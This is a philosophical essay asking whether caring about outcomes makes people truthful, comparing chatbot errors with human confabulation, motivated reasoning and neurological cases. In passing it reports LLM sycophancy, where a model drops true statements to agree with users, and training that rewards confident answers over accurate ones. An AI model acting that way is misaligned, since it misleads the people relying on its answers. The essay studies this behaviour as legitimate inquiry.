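# Human Confabulation and the Claim That Caring Makes Us Truthful

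## The claim that truthfulness depends on caring

Some philosophers of artificial intelligence have long argued that machines are indifferent to truth because nothing is at stake for them. A person who gets something wrong may lose money or a friend, and minds the loss, but a computer program has nothing to lose. On this view, people are truthful because they care, and a machine that cannot care cannot be truthful, however good its answers look. The argument goes back to the 1970s, and philosophers took it up again when chatbots such as ChatGPT became common. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce new text.

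The claim is that nobody could be truthful without caring. Caring here means being in a position where how things turn out matters to the agent itself. Truthfulness is the disposition to try to find out what is true and to say it.

### Computers that "don't give a damn"

The best-known version of the claim comes from the American philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in a 1979 essay that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026), a post by a philosopher who had the same doctoral supervisor as Haugeland, explains care as a way of being involved in a world where some things matter and others are trivial. Haugeland did not mean that computers lack affection. The argument behind his quip begins with reading rather than honesty.

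Haugeland asked what a machine would need in order to understand ordinary language, and part of his answer was background knowledge. In the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", grammar alone doesn't show whether the coat or the tub was wet, so a reader has to know what people do with wet coats. But he thought some of the requirements concerned the reader's own life. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on his essay, reproduces his story about a friend's tame white rat. A dog frightened the rat, which ran so far up her trouser leg that she had to let down her jeans in public, very sheepishly, to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to stupid and some closer to bashful, and a translator can pick the right one only by seeing that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland argued that embarrassment makes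 sense only to a being with a self that it values and that an awkward moment can damage. He concluded that "only such a being can read", meaning one that cares who it is.

Pagondiotis and Haugeland's 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, makes the step from understanding to truth easier to follow. Haugeland said that a thought can be about something only if it can also be wrong about it, and whether it is wrong has to depend on the thing itself. For example, a scientific theory permits only some of the conceivable results of an experiment, so scientists who test it risk getting a result it rules out. But that risk does no good unless they mind when theory and observation clash. Someone who "didn't give a damn" about such clashes could not be a scientist. Haugeland called this minding ordinary responsibility, and he ranked above it a rarer and more painful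 kind, which is facing the possibility that the whole theory has to be given up.

Part of Haugeland's essay was out of date by the time Lemelin (2025) reread it in *Haugeland's understanding*, published in *Continental Philosophy Review*. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT, given the raincoat sentence, answers that the coat was wet and explains why. He grants that today's LLMs appear to meet every requirement Haugeland set out except caring itself. This raises the question of what caring adds if the machine's answers are as good without it.

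Lemelin replies that caring changes the nature of every capacity a person has, so human reading and machine text processing were never the same ability. He calls this view "transformative" and rejects what he calls an additive view, on which human understanding is the sort of text processing an LLM does plus a sense of self. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, he equates giving a damn with the capacity to take responsibility for one's own finite life. He imagines a biologist studying cell division, for whom getting the details right affects her goals, her self-esteem and her life among other people. Because she cares, she revises her ideas to fit the details instead of imposing boundaries of her own. Lemelin thinks LLMs have no such care, and he calls this their "constitutive indifference".

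This defends Haugeland's view against ChatGPT's success, but only by giving up any appeal to performance. If caring need not show in the answers, no test of a machine's answers can refute or support the view. We can still test the part about people. The biologist is supposed to attend more closely to her cells because it matters to her, and we can observe whether people with something at stake do attend more closely.

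Haugeland's favourite case, the scientist whose whole speciality may collapse, should also worry his followers. Lemelin quotes Haugeland asking who such a person would be, professionally, afterwards. The scientist has a powerful reason to get the answer right, but an equally powerful reason to hope that the theory stands. Haugeland admired scientists who give the theory up anyway and called their burden onerous, which suggests that he did not expect caring to be enough by itself.

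*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) disputes an earlier step in the argument. It contends that Haugeland never showed that a system must reproduce the workings of a human ego to understand people who have one. It adds that even if a system must do so, it could simulate those workings without having an ego, much as an actor can play shame without being ashamed. This may well be right about understanding, but it does not show that the system would be truthful, since a system could understand embarrassment perfectly and still have no interest in getting anything right.

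### Liars, bullshitters and ChatGPT

Philosophers call speech that shows this lack of interest in the truth "bullshit". Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *On Bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986, distinguished the bullshitter from the liar. A man who lies about how much money is in his pocket must have some belief about the amount, and he builds his falsehood around that belief. The bullshitter needs no such belief, because he says whatever suits his purpose, regardless of whether it is true. Frankfurt located the essence of bullshit in this "indifference to how things really are". He also thought it a greater enemy of truth than lying, because the liar at least responds to the facts, while a person who bullshits too much may lose the habit of looking at them.

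Frankfurt introduces the related idea of humbug with a Fourth of July orator who speaks grandly about the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. The orator wants his audience to think he is a patriot and a man of deep feeling, and he isn't trying to mislead anyone about American history.

So the orator cares, perhaps a great deal, about his reputation, and he chooses his words to serve it. This matters for the argument about machines because a speaker can be indifferent to truth with nothing at stake, or with something at stake that does not depend on being right. Anyone who holds that caring makes people truthful has to add that they must care about the truth, or about something that depends on being right.

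Frankfurt did think that people would generally care about the truth. He argued elsewhere that nobody can live without it, that people cannot easily fail to notice this, and that indifference to it "would quickly prove fatal". This is hard to dispute for beliefs about which mushrooms are poisonous or where a cliff ends. It is less convincing for beliefs about the Founding Fathers, since a speaker can be wrong about them all his life without coming to harm.

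The Glasgow philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied Frankfurt's idea to LLMs in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They objected to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", as engineers and journalists do, because the word suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and misperceives it. In their account, an LLM estimates which word is likely to come next, given the words so far, and its goal, if it has one, is to produce text that looks human. They argue that concern for truth plays no part in this process, even when the resulting sentences are correct.

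The three philosophers distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth and with no intent to mislead the audience about this lack of concern. With hard bullshit, the speaker also tries to deceive people about what he is up to. In the recorded explanation *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries gives the example of politicians who praise their great country to look principled when they want power. The philosophers say that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. Whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it has intentions, and they call that suggestion more controversial.

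Humphries adds that LLMs are soft bullshitters by definition, because they cannot care about the truth. The charge therefore does not depend on how many mistakes ChatGPT makes, and would still apply if it made none. A 2026 column in The Bachelor, a student newspaper at Wabash College in Indiana, accepts this and says that all of an LLM's output is bullshit, even if most of it is true. The column also considers the objection that the companies which build LLMs surely care about accuracy, since nobody would pay for a useless product. It answers that people grade the models' outputs during training and tend to prefer clear, confident answers. If so, the people behind an LLM do care, but some of their care has gone into rewarding clarity and confidence rather than accuracy.

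### Being truthful and being right

Suppose a tourist asks a guide when a bridge opened. The guide has no idea but wants to seem well informed, so he says 1874, which happens to be right. His answer is true, but he was still bullshitting. Frankfurt allowed for such cases. He compared bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing; what is wrong with it is how it was made.

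Getting one date right by luck does not make the guide worth listening to. But if he had overheard other guides for years, so that the dates that came to mind were usually correct, he would be reliable, in the sense that most of what he said would be true, whatever his motives. He still would not be truthful. Hicks and colleagues describe ChatGPT similarly, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. If the people who wrote the training text were right more often than chance, a likely continuation of a text will often be true, and the chatbot may also be right more often than chance without intending to convey truths.

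The claim that truthfulness depends on caring can therefore mean two things. It may mean that trying to get things right is a form of caring, which makes the claim nearly true by definition, and the guide doesn't count as truthful. Or it may mean that people who care are right more often. The second reading is the useful one for a tourist, a patient or a judge, but it could be false.

### Three ways of being sincerely wrong

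Lies and bullshit are failures of truthfulness. Psychologists also study failures in people who are, as far as anyone can tell, quite sincere.

Confabulation is giving a false or ungrounded account with no intent to deceive. The speaker lacks a memory or a reason, makes one up without realizing it, and takes it to be real. For example, a man who is late because he dawdled over breakfast might sincerely blame the traffic, though the roads were clear. This fits the end of Frankfurt's essay, where he doubts that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know.

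People show choice blindness when they fail to report that their choice has been secretly swapped for something else. They often also give reasons for preferring the option they didn't choose. For example, a diner orders lentil soup, the kitchen sends out tomato without telling him, and he finishes the bowl and says he had felt like tomato today.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. The reasoner may be unaware of the wish and may feel that they are weighing the evidence as usual. For example, a woman who already wants a particular car finds the favourable reviews thorough and the unfavourable ones sloppy. Psychologists call it wishful thinking when the reasoner judges a pleasant outcome to be more likely than the evidence warrants.

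### Two kinds of stake

Most later work on motivated reasoning builds on a distinction drawn by the social psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). Some people approach a question wanting to be accurate, while others want a particular answer, which she called having a directional goal. People who want to be accurate use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones they consider most likely to produce the answer they want. According to the abstract of *The case for motivated reasoning*, however, people with a directional goal can reach that answer only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable.

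Kunda's goals are states of mind, but we can divide people's situations in a similar way. A person has a stake in accuracy when they stand to gain or lose depending on whether their belief is correct. They have a stake in the conclusion when a gain or loss makes one answer more welcome than another, regardless of which is correct. The match is imperfect, because a person can stand to lose from an error without ever thinking about it.

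A bookmaker setting odds on a horse race has a stake in accuracy. If he underrates a horse, he offers odds that are too generous, and shrewd customers win money from him. If he overrates it, they bet with another bookmaker. As long as his odds are sound, he has little reason to prefer one winner to another.

A parent deciding whether a daughter is a gifted violinist wants the answer to be yes, because that would be delightful and would justify years of fees, while a no would hurt. Being wrong has little effect on the parent for a long time. Kunda's limit applies, so the parent will not mistake a child who cannot hold a tune for a prodigy, but the parent can still dwell on the one good recital and blame the accompanist for the others. The two stakes can also occur together. A parent about to sell the house to pay for a conservatoire has a strong reason to get the answer right, but still wants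 one answer more than the other.

By any ordinary measure the parent cares more than the bookmaker, but most people would sooner trust the bookmaker's estimate. Haugeland and Frankfurt both wrote as though having something to lose would make a person pay attention to the facts, and for the bookmaker it probably does. Lemelin concedes in passing that humans make mistakes and bullshit too, a remark that others have developed into the parity objection. Nobody in this dispute denies that people care, but the question is whether caring makes them reliable or whether that depends on the kind of stake they have.

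## The objection from human error, and what it can refute

The usual answer to the complaint that chatbots make things up is that people do too. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave this answer in an interview with StarTalk (2026). He said that "people confabulate all the time", and then joked that he had just made that up. He wanted people to call a chatbot's inventions confabulations instead of hallucinations, because psychologists have studied confabulation in people since at least the 1930s.

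Hinton argues that people construct memories rather than retrieve them from a stored record. On his account, events change the strengths of the connections between brain cells, and someone trying to remember a holiday uses those connections to construct something plausible. If the holiday was years ago, some details will be right and others wrong, and the person may be equally confident of both. A chatbot also constructs its answers from connection strengths rather than retrieving stored sentences. Hinton's main example was John Dean, a Watergate witness who misremembered White House meetings without lying. He concluded that confabulating makes chatbots "much more like people, not less like people".

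Hinton was describing chatbots and didn't mention caring. But his remark becomes the parity objection to Haugeland's view once we add that the people who confabulate have something at stake. People then have the same failing that critics hold against chatbots, so that failing cannot show what the critics wanted it to show about chatbots.

### Whether people and chatbots make the same mistakes

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected an earlier version of the comparison in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. In a talk in Toronto, Hinton had used Marcus as an example of human confabulation, saying that Marcus didn't understand neural networks and so made up an account of how they work. Marcus replied that people rarely invent things wholesale, leaving aside disorders such as schizophrenia. ChatGPT had claimed that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta, and he said he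 had never met a person who would make up something like that except as a joke. He guessed that the program had confused him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated the book *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

His more general point was that the same error can have different causes. A man who forgets where he left his car keys and a program that invents a chicken both get something wrong, but it doesn't follow that the same thing went wrong inside them. In a shorter post, Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, lists reasons why people say false things: they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. LLMs don't lie, he says, because they have no intentions, egos or financial interests. Their true and false sentences come from a single process, which reconstructs the words that are likely in the context, and they never check the result. (Many chatbots can now look things up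 before they answer, so "never" is out of date.)

This list is awkward for the claim that caring makes people truthful. Marcus mentions ego and financial interests as sources of falsehood, and people have both because they care how things turn out. A machine without them lacks one common reason for saying false things.

Some human errors also look more like a chatbot's than he allows. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, describe a memory experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and "wake". Many later remember, with confidence, seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. The usual explanation is that the listed words activate related words in memory, including "sleep". They also describe the Moses illusion, in which people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two",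 although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller LLMs often gave the same answer. If Marcus is right about Gary Oswalt, the chicken came from an association too, though it is a much bigger mistake than adding "sleep" to a list.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* is closer to his view. It describes "unhumanlike failures", such as a system that outdoes people at advanced mathematics and then fails at an elementary-school problem. We would be very surprised if a mathematician did this. *Jagged Intelligence* also reports that such failures have persisted as the systems progressed.

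In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind, and that even its strange failures prove little to the contrary. They answer the long list of those failures with a section headed "All of This, and More is True of Humans!" Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever accept that the kind of mistake can matter as well as the number. Someone who says the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who says it is "grilled cheese sandwiches" seems not to have understood the question.

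But Cappelen and Dever think a bizarre answer often stops looking bizarre once we know its cause. In one of their examples, ChatGPT explains in detail how a man called Dave Yeates crossed the English Channel on foot at low tide. The question asked for the world record, which presupposed that somebody had walked across, so no direct answer could be correct. If ChatGPT has a powerful compulsion to do what people ask, they suggest, it will produce nonsense just to produce something. This may well defend the idea that ChatGPT has a mind, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is truthful. A speaker who would rather say anything than leave a question unanswered is much like the tour guide who says that the bridge opened in 1874.

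If Marcus is right that chatbots go wrong in a way that people never do, then we can learn little from human error about how chatbots work. But the parity objection relies on human error to show that caring doesn't keep people from falsehood, and that would be just as true if chatbots had never existed. Marcus makes a stronger point when he adds that human mistakes don't correct the chatbot's. A wrong dose of medicine is equally dangerous whoever recommends it. The doctor's error rate matters when a patient has to choose between the doctor and the chatbot.

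The choice of word can't settle the dispute either. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, point out that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" are all metaphors borrowed from talk about human minds. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, prefers "confabulation". He asked the chatbot Grok about "13 monkeys in a blender", a phrase he had invented, and Grok offered a meaning, a Reddit post and a possible band name. He thinks this is too orderly for bullshit, which he compares to walking through a library and reading out sentences at random. But bullshit can be orderly too, as with Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator, whose speech is orderly because he has a purpose. "Confabulation" is also a problem because psychologists use it for accounts that people give sincerely, and the two sides disagree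 partly about whether a chatbot can be sincere.

### An inflated picture of people

Cameron Buckner, a philosopher of cognitive science, coined the word "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), a paper about research on animal minds. The word, which is useful to the objectors, combines "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation". It means the habit of comparing other minds with an inflated, partly made-up picture of our own. For example, a researcher might deny that chimpanzees understand what others can see, on the grounds that they only respond to cues such as head direction, without asking how much people rely on the same cues.

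Lemelin's example of the biologist who revises her ideas to fit the details of her cells shows the danger. She is a good scientist doing good work, so comparing ChatGPT with her sets an ordinary machine answer against an ideal human one. It would be fairer to compare ChatGPT with someone who half remembers a biology course and doesn't want to look ignorant. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives *Going Whole Hog* some support here, since it agrees that traditional philosophical views contain anthropomorphizing assumptions.

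Still, a more modest picture of people only lowers the standard a machine has to meet, and we would have to examine the machine to find out whether it does. Buckner's point also doesn't rule out that people are unimpressive on average and would be worse if they cared less.

### The argument step by step

We can write out the parity objection as follows:

1. People care how things turn out for them.
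2. People nevertheless confabulate, and reason toward the conclusions they want.
3. So caring does not secure truthfulness.
4. So an AI system's lack of caring does not put truthfulness out of its reach.

The objector needs examples of people who have a stake in the matter they are wrong about, or at least in how their answer makes them look. People clearly care how their lives go, but it is less obvious that they care about every question they are asked. A shopper explaining why she picked one jar of jam over another, for example, may not care at all.

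There is good evidence that people confabulate and engage in motivated reasoning, but whether these are failures of truthfulness is a further question. A truthful person tries to find out what is true, and says it. A confabulator does say what she believes, but she believes it without having tried to find out whether it is true. Perhaps she would have tried if she had noticed the gap in her memory. In that case it seems fairer to call her unreliable than untruthful, and the objection shows less about truthfulness than it appears to.

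If we grant that these are failures of truthfulness, then caring doesn't secure truthfulness. To secure it, caring would have to be enough by itself, so a single person who cares and is untruthful is a counterexample.

The argument's last step fails. Some candles don't light even in a room full of air, so air doesn't guarantee a flame, but it doesn't follow that a candle could burn without air. Similarly, caring people might often fail to be truthful even if nothing could be truthful without caring.

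An objector can try to repair the argument by pointing out that some people who care are truthful and others aren't, so something other than caring must make the difference, and perhaps a machine could have it. It might be a good memory, training, or an editor who checks the facts. This is reasonable, but a factor that makes the difference among people who care may not be enough without caring. A dry wick often determines whether a candle lights, yet a candle with a dry wick won't burn in a vacuum. The objector still has to show that the memory, the training or the editor can produce truthfulness without anyone caring.

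### Sufficient, necessary, or a matter of degree

The claim that truthfulness depends on caring can take three forms, and it matters a great deal which one the objector is attacking.

Human error refutes the sufficiency claim, which is that whoever cares will be truthful. However, it is hard to find a philosopher who held it. Haugeland thought the responsibility he admired in scientists was rare and painful, and Frankfurt's bullshitters care about all sorts of things. The claim is more common in everyday reassurances, such as that a surgeon must be right about an operation because her reputation depends on it.

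The necessity claim is that nothing can be truthful without caring. Everyone who has ever confabulated belonged to a species that cares, so we cannot learn from their errors what a speaker that doesn't care would do. Cappelen and Dever discuss a closely related argument by Butlin and Viebahn that LLMs cannot make assertions. According to that argument, a speaker can assert something only if it can be sanctioned for breaking the rules of assertion. A sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and nothing is good or bad for an LLM.

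Cappelen and Dever call their standard response to arguments of this form "Not Needed". They grant that the machine lacks something but deny that the thing is necessary, ideally by pointing to a known example that manages without it. Their favourite examples are human beings. People differ enormously in their bodies, abilities and ways of life, so a condition that even one ordinary speaker fails to meet is probably not necessary for speaking. Cappelen and Dever also recommend that critics check whether an objection to machine minds would count against human minds as well.

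The objection from human error works well against a demand for perfect consistency, which no human meets, but not against a demand for caring, which practically everyone meets. The objector can point to many people who care and are wrong, but the objection requires someone who doesn't care and is right. *Deflating Deflationism* has a similar limit. Grzankowski and colleagues show that a failure need not mean the underlying ability is missing, as when an LLM miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks rather than letters. They conclude that we may sometimes credit LLMs with beliefs and desires, but urge more caution about conscious experience. It is far from clear whether caring belongs with beliefs and desires or with conscious experience.

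Reliability without caring would be better evidence. A thermometer is reliable about the temperature and doesn't care about anything, so it refutes the necessity claim if that claim is about reliability. Defenders of the claim will want to restrict it to open-ended questions, including new ones, and to speakers who can tell when they don't know. A machine that matched a careful person's accuracy on such questions, and withheld answers when it should, would be serious evidence against the restricted claim. But if trying to get things right already counts as caring, the claim is true by definition and no score is evidence for or against it.

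The degree claim, that caring improves reliability other things being equal, is the most plausible of these claims and the most useful to someone deciding whom to believe. A list of human errors doesn't refute it, just as a list of people who died wearing seat belts doesn't show that seat belts are useless. To test it, we need to compare the same sort of people answering the same sort of question with more at stake and with less. We also need to separate the two kinds of stake. If a bonus for correct answers made people more reliable, and a bonus that depended on the company's drug working made them less reliable, the degree claim would be true only of the first kind of caring.

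### What else might make people reliable

Evidence could also come from finding that people are reliable for some reason other than caring. Suppose a bored cashier gives correct change all day because the till works it out. His reliability doesn't depend on his caring, which we could test by switching off the till. Much of what people get right may similarly depend on written records, routine or colleagues who object. A defender can reply that somebody cared enough to design the till. But somebody also designed the chatbot, so the reply suggests that the speaker need not be the one who cares.

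Mark Alfano's *Expanding the Situationist Challenge to Responsibilist Virtue Epistemology* (2012) makes a broader case of this kind. Responsibilist virtue epistemologists explain knowledge by character traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and intellectual courage. Situationists are sceptical about character because of experiments in which minor features of a situation change what people do. Alfano argues that three statements cannot all be true: that most people know quite a lot, that knowledge comes from intellectual virtue, and that most people's intellectual conduct depends too heavily on trivial circumstances to count as virtuous.

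Alfano's evidence includes experiments in which people solved a practical puzzle more often after watching a comedy film. He also used Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people had to say which of several lines matched another in length after a group of Asch's accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. People hardly ever made mistakes when working alone, but they gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time. Alfano thought that people have, at best, narrow traits, such as courage that lasts only until several others disagree with them.

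This is a problem for anyone who thinks a stable concern for truth explains why people are usually right, since the subjects who saw the comedy presumably didn't care more about the puzzle than those who saw something else. It is less of a problem for the degree claim, because a trait can be fragile and still help. Asch's subjects also had something at stake, because it is unpleasant to contradict a whole room. Their errors may come from caring about the wrong thing, in which case the experiment counts against treating "caring" as a single quantity.

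### A standard that the speaker accepts

Defenders of the claim that caring makes us truthful can reply that human and machine errors differ in a way that counting them would not reveal. Suppose a woman says she spent Tuesday evening at the gym, and a friend shows her a photograph of her at a party that evening. She will probably be embarrassed and take it back. She was wrong by a standard she accepts. On this view, the machine accepts no standard, so its false sentences are faults only from our point of view.

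*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a recent version of this reply. It argues that developers train models on human ratings that reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. It calls the result "structural indifference".

Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) helps make the reply more exact. Williams divided truthfulness into the virtues of Accuracy, which is taking the trouble to get one's beliefs right, and Sincerity, which is saying what one believes. He thought any community whose members share information needs both. If someone on a hill can see what people in the valley cannot, they need her to look carefully and report honestly. He also argued that people have to value these virtues for their own sake, since there will always be occasions when carelessness or lying would benefit them.

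Confabulators and wishful thinkers have Sincerity but fall short in Accuracy. Williams regarded wishful thinking as one of the main obstacles to Accuracy, which suggests that he saw the danger in caring as well as the need for it. A liar may have Accuracy but lack Sincerity, because he forms his beliefs carefully and keeps them to himself. It is unclear whether a chatbot can have Sincerity, because that depends on whether it has beliefs to report.

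So the woman at the gym differs from a machine that accepts no standard. We can blame her for carelessness and sensibly ask her to be more careful. But she didn't apply her standard, because she didn't notice that there was anything to check, and that is what makes her a confabulator. Until the friend produced the photograph, anyone who relied on her was as badly off as if she had accepted no standard.

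A speaker who accepts a standard should respond to challenges accordingly. She should withdraw what is false and stand by what is true when the challenger is mistaken. A chatbot that apologizes and changes its answer has shown only the first of these. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with users regardless of accuracy, and a sycophantic chatbot will withdraw true statements as well as false ones. We can run the same test on people, who don't always pass it either, since some defend a mistake harder once somebody has pointed it out.

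*The Polite Liar* also goes too far in treating indifference as part of an LLM's design. A developer who rewards a model only when a program confirms its answer to a sum is rewarding correctness, whatever the model cares about. *Machine Bullshit* measures indifference to truth and finds that training on human ratings is associated with more of it. If training can increase this indifference, presumably different training could reduce it.

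### Truthfulness as a relation to other people

Another reply is that truthfulness concerns how a speaker treats a listener, not scores. Almotahari (2025) develops this reply in the most detail in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. He starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers try to make their contributions informative, well founded, relevant and clear. For example, a man at a railway station might ask a lost-looking stranger whether she needs help. If she says yes and begins to explain, and he replies that he was only curious and wishes her luck, he has said nothing false, but he has failed to do his part in a conversation he started.

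Almotahari says that a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect": she gives proper weight to what her listener is trying to find out, and acts accordingly. He thinks LLMs are incapable of this, and calls that view his version of Haugeland's remark about computers. He argues that respect within a joint activity calls for respect in return, because someone who benefits from a partner's efforts without reciprocating is freeloading. So if an LLM had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. But a user who closes the browser tab while the LLM is still answering owes it no apology, so he concludes that the LLM had no such respect for the user.

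He then argues that to assert something is to exercise an ability to pass on knowledge by cooperating with a listener. If LLMs cannot cooperate, they cannot make assertions, and he doubts that they even understand what it means for an English sentence to be true. So he thinks it may be too generous to call them bullshitters, because a human bullshitter at least knows how truth is supposed to govern what he says.

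The obvious objection is that a sufficiently accurate LLM could pass on knowledge without respecting anyone. Almotahari agrees, but he compares this to learning from the reliable calls of macaques, and maintains that in the distinctively human way of passing on knowledge, a speaker gives her word. He allows that people may often learn from each other in the less cooperative way, since his claim is about how conversation ought to work.

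The parity objection does not refute his account, because the account describes cases where things go as they should, and confabulation is not one of them. But this also means that the account gives a listener no reason to expect more truth from a speaker who respects her. The next man at the station may respect the stranger, want her to catch her train, and still confidently send her to a platform that closed last year, when a departure board would have shown her the right one.

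The argument about the browser tab also works only if we in fact owe LLMs nothing. Some users feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari attributes this to a kind of make-believe, like the discomfort some players feel when a video game rewards cruelty to animals. That seems plausible, but someone who already believed that LLMs respect their users could equally say that closing the tab is slightly rude.

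A further difficulty is that the vulnerability he thinks entitles people to respect also gives them a reason to deny that they were wrong. He suggests that we owe discursive respect to beings that disrespect can harm, by making them "feel small" or by threatening how they understand themselves, and that we don't owe it to LLMs because they cannot suffer in this way. But the man who sent the stranger to a closed platform can feel small, and he may insist that it was open this morning because admitting that he was guessing would be humiliating.

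### Whether the people in the experiments care

A defender may also say that the experiments behind the parity objection test people who don't care whether their answers are right. If a psychologist asks shoppers why they preferred one jar of jam, a wrong answer has no consequences for them, so they will say whatever comes to mind. Anyone who thinks that caring produces truthfulness should expect this. On this view, the experiments may even support the claim.

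This reply is good as far as it goes, and it means that an objector cannot rely on the jam example. But if caring about one's life in general is not enough, and people are truthful only when they care about the particular question, then the claim applies to much less of what people say. Much conversation is about matters on which nobody loses anything by being wrong. On those matters, caring would give people no advantage over machines.

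The shoppers may also care about how their answers make them look. Most adults want to appear to have reasons for what they do, and "I don't know, I just picked one" can feel like a poor answer to give a scientist. If so, a shopper has a motive to conclude that she chose sensibly, even if she has no stake in being accurate.

Defenders of the claim should not infer from the mistake itself that the person didn't really care, because then no experiment could refute the claim. We have to measure caring separately from accuracy, for instance by how much money a person stands to lose, how much time she is willing to spend on the question, or how a wrong answer would affect the rest of her life.

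## Patients who confabulate

Unlike the shoppers who chose jam, some people with brain damage suffer serious consequences from their mistakes because they act on what they say. They leave hospital to keep appointments that don't exist, or try to use a paralysed arm. Neurologists have studied such patients for more than a century.

### A mother with a baby to feed

In the late 1880s the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described alcoholic patients with severe memory loss who gave detailed accounts of events that had never happened. Their condition, now known as Korsakoff's syndrome, comes from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). Doctors later found the same behaviour after head injuries, infections and bleeding in the brain.

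The neurologist Armin Schnider (2003) describes a 58-year-old woman who was in hospital because an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of an artery, had burst near the front of her brain. The damage included the back of her orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes. She believed that she was at home and regularly worried that she had to feed her baby, who was in fact over 30 years old.

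Her belief was presumably correct once, since she had had a baby who needed feeding. Schnider reports that the elements of such stories can nearly always be traced to real events in the patient's past. He found it easier to persuade a mother like her that the baby had already eaten than that the baby had grown up.

Nothing in this suggests that she was indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense. She wasn't choosing her words for their effect, and a mother who thinks her baby is hungry has good reason to find out whether it is. But the hospital around her should have made her doubt that she was at home, and it didn't. Another of Schnider's patients, in hospital in Berne, thought he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" He described the evidence honestly, but it didn't change his belief.

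Schnider and his colleagues tested an old explanation, that such patients invent things to hide embarrassing gaps in their memory. They asked about things that don't exist, such as where Premola is and who Princess Lolita is. Patients who confabulated were no more likely to make up an answer than patients with amnesia who didn't confabulate. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that patients also don't confabulate about what they did on 13 March 1985, a date nobody would expect them to remember. They can apparently recognize that they don't know an answer when nothing comes to mind, but they confabulate when what comes to mind belongs to another time.

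Embarrassment may still explain milder cases. In a later review, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013), Schnider separates the confabulations that patients act on from "momentary" ones, which they produce in conversation and are the most commonly reported kind. He accepts that a wish to fill gaps probably explains some of the momentary ones.

### The chicken and the shovel

A patient of the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux produced the best-known confabulation in a laboratory. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually controls speech.

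The experimenters showed a chicken claw to the patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, and asked him to choose related pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which went with the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, only the left hemisphere could answer, and it had no information about the snow. As *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* points out, we would expect him to explain the chicken and not the shovel. Instead he said "Oh, that's simple" and explained both, saying that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

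Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that fits whatever information it has into an explanation. According to *Creative brains*, this system cannot tolerate uncertainty and makes connections even when they are premature.

The patient's answer was a sensible guess. Anyone who had seen a chicken claw and then found himself pointing to a chicken and a shovel might think of a coop. His mistake was to offer the guess as his reason. He had little chance of catching it, since he had no sign that a picture was missing, and he had nothing to lose by being wrong. The case shows that an invented reason can feel like a known one, but we can learn much less from it about whether a stake in accuracy would have helped.

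The separation between the hemispheres is also less complete than this experiment suggests. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of the split-brain patient DDC, notes growing evidence that such patients can say whether something has appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where. However, a patient could notice that something appeared without knowing that it was snow.

### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

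A stroke can paralyse one side of the body and leave the patient unaware of it. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914, after seeing two patients who were paralysed on the left. It occurs in 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke, according to *The neurological implications of metacognition*. When a doctor asks such a patient to clap, the patient may still deny the paralysis after one hand fails to move. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* describes some patients who claim to have made movements that never happened.

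Being unaware of paralysis is dangerous. A woman who thinks both her legs work may try to walk to the bathroom and fall. Yet *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* reports that patients often deny the paralysis in words while their actions suggest some knowledge of it. For example, a patient might say that both arms are fine but reach for the middle of a tray, as someone with only one good hand would.

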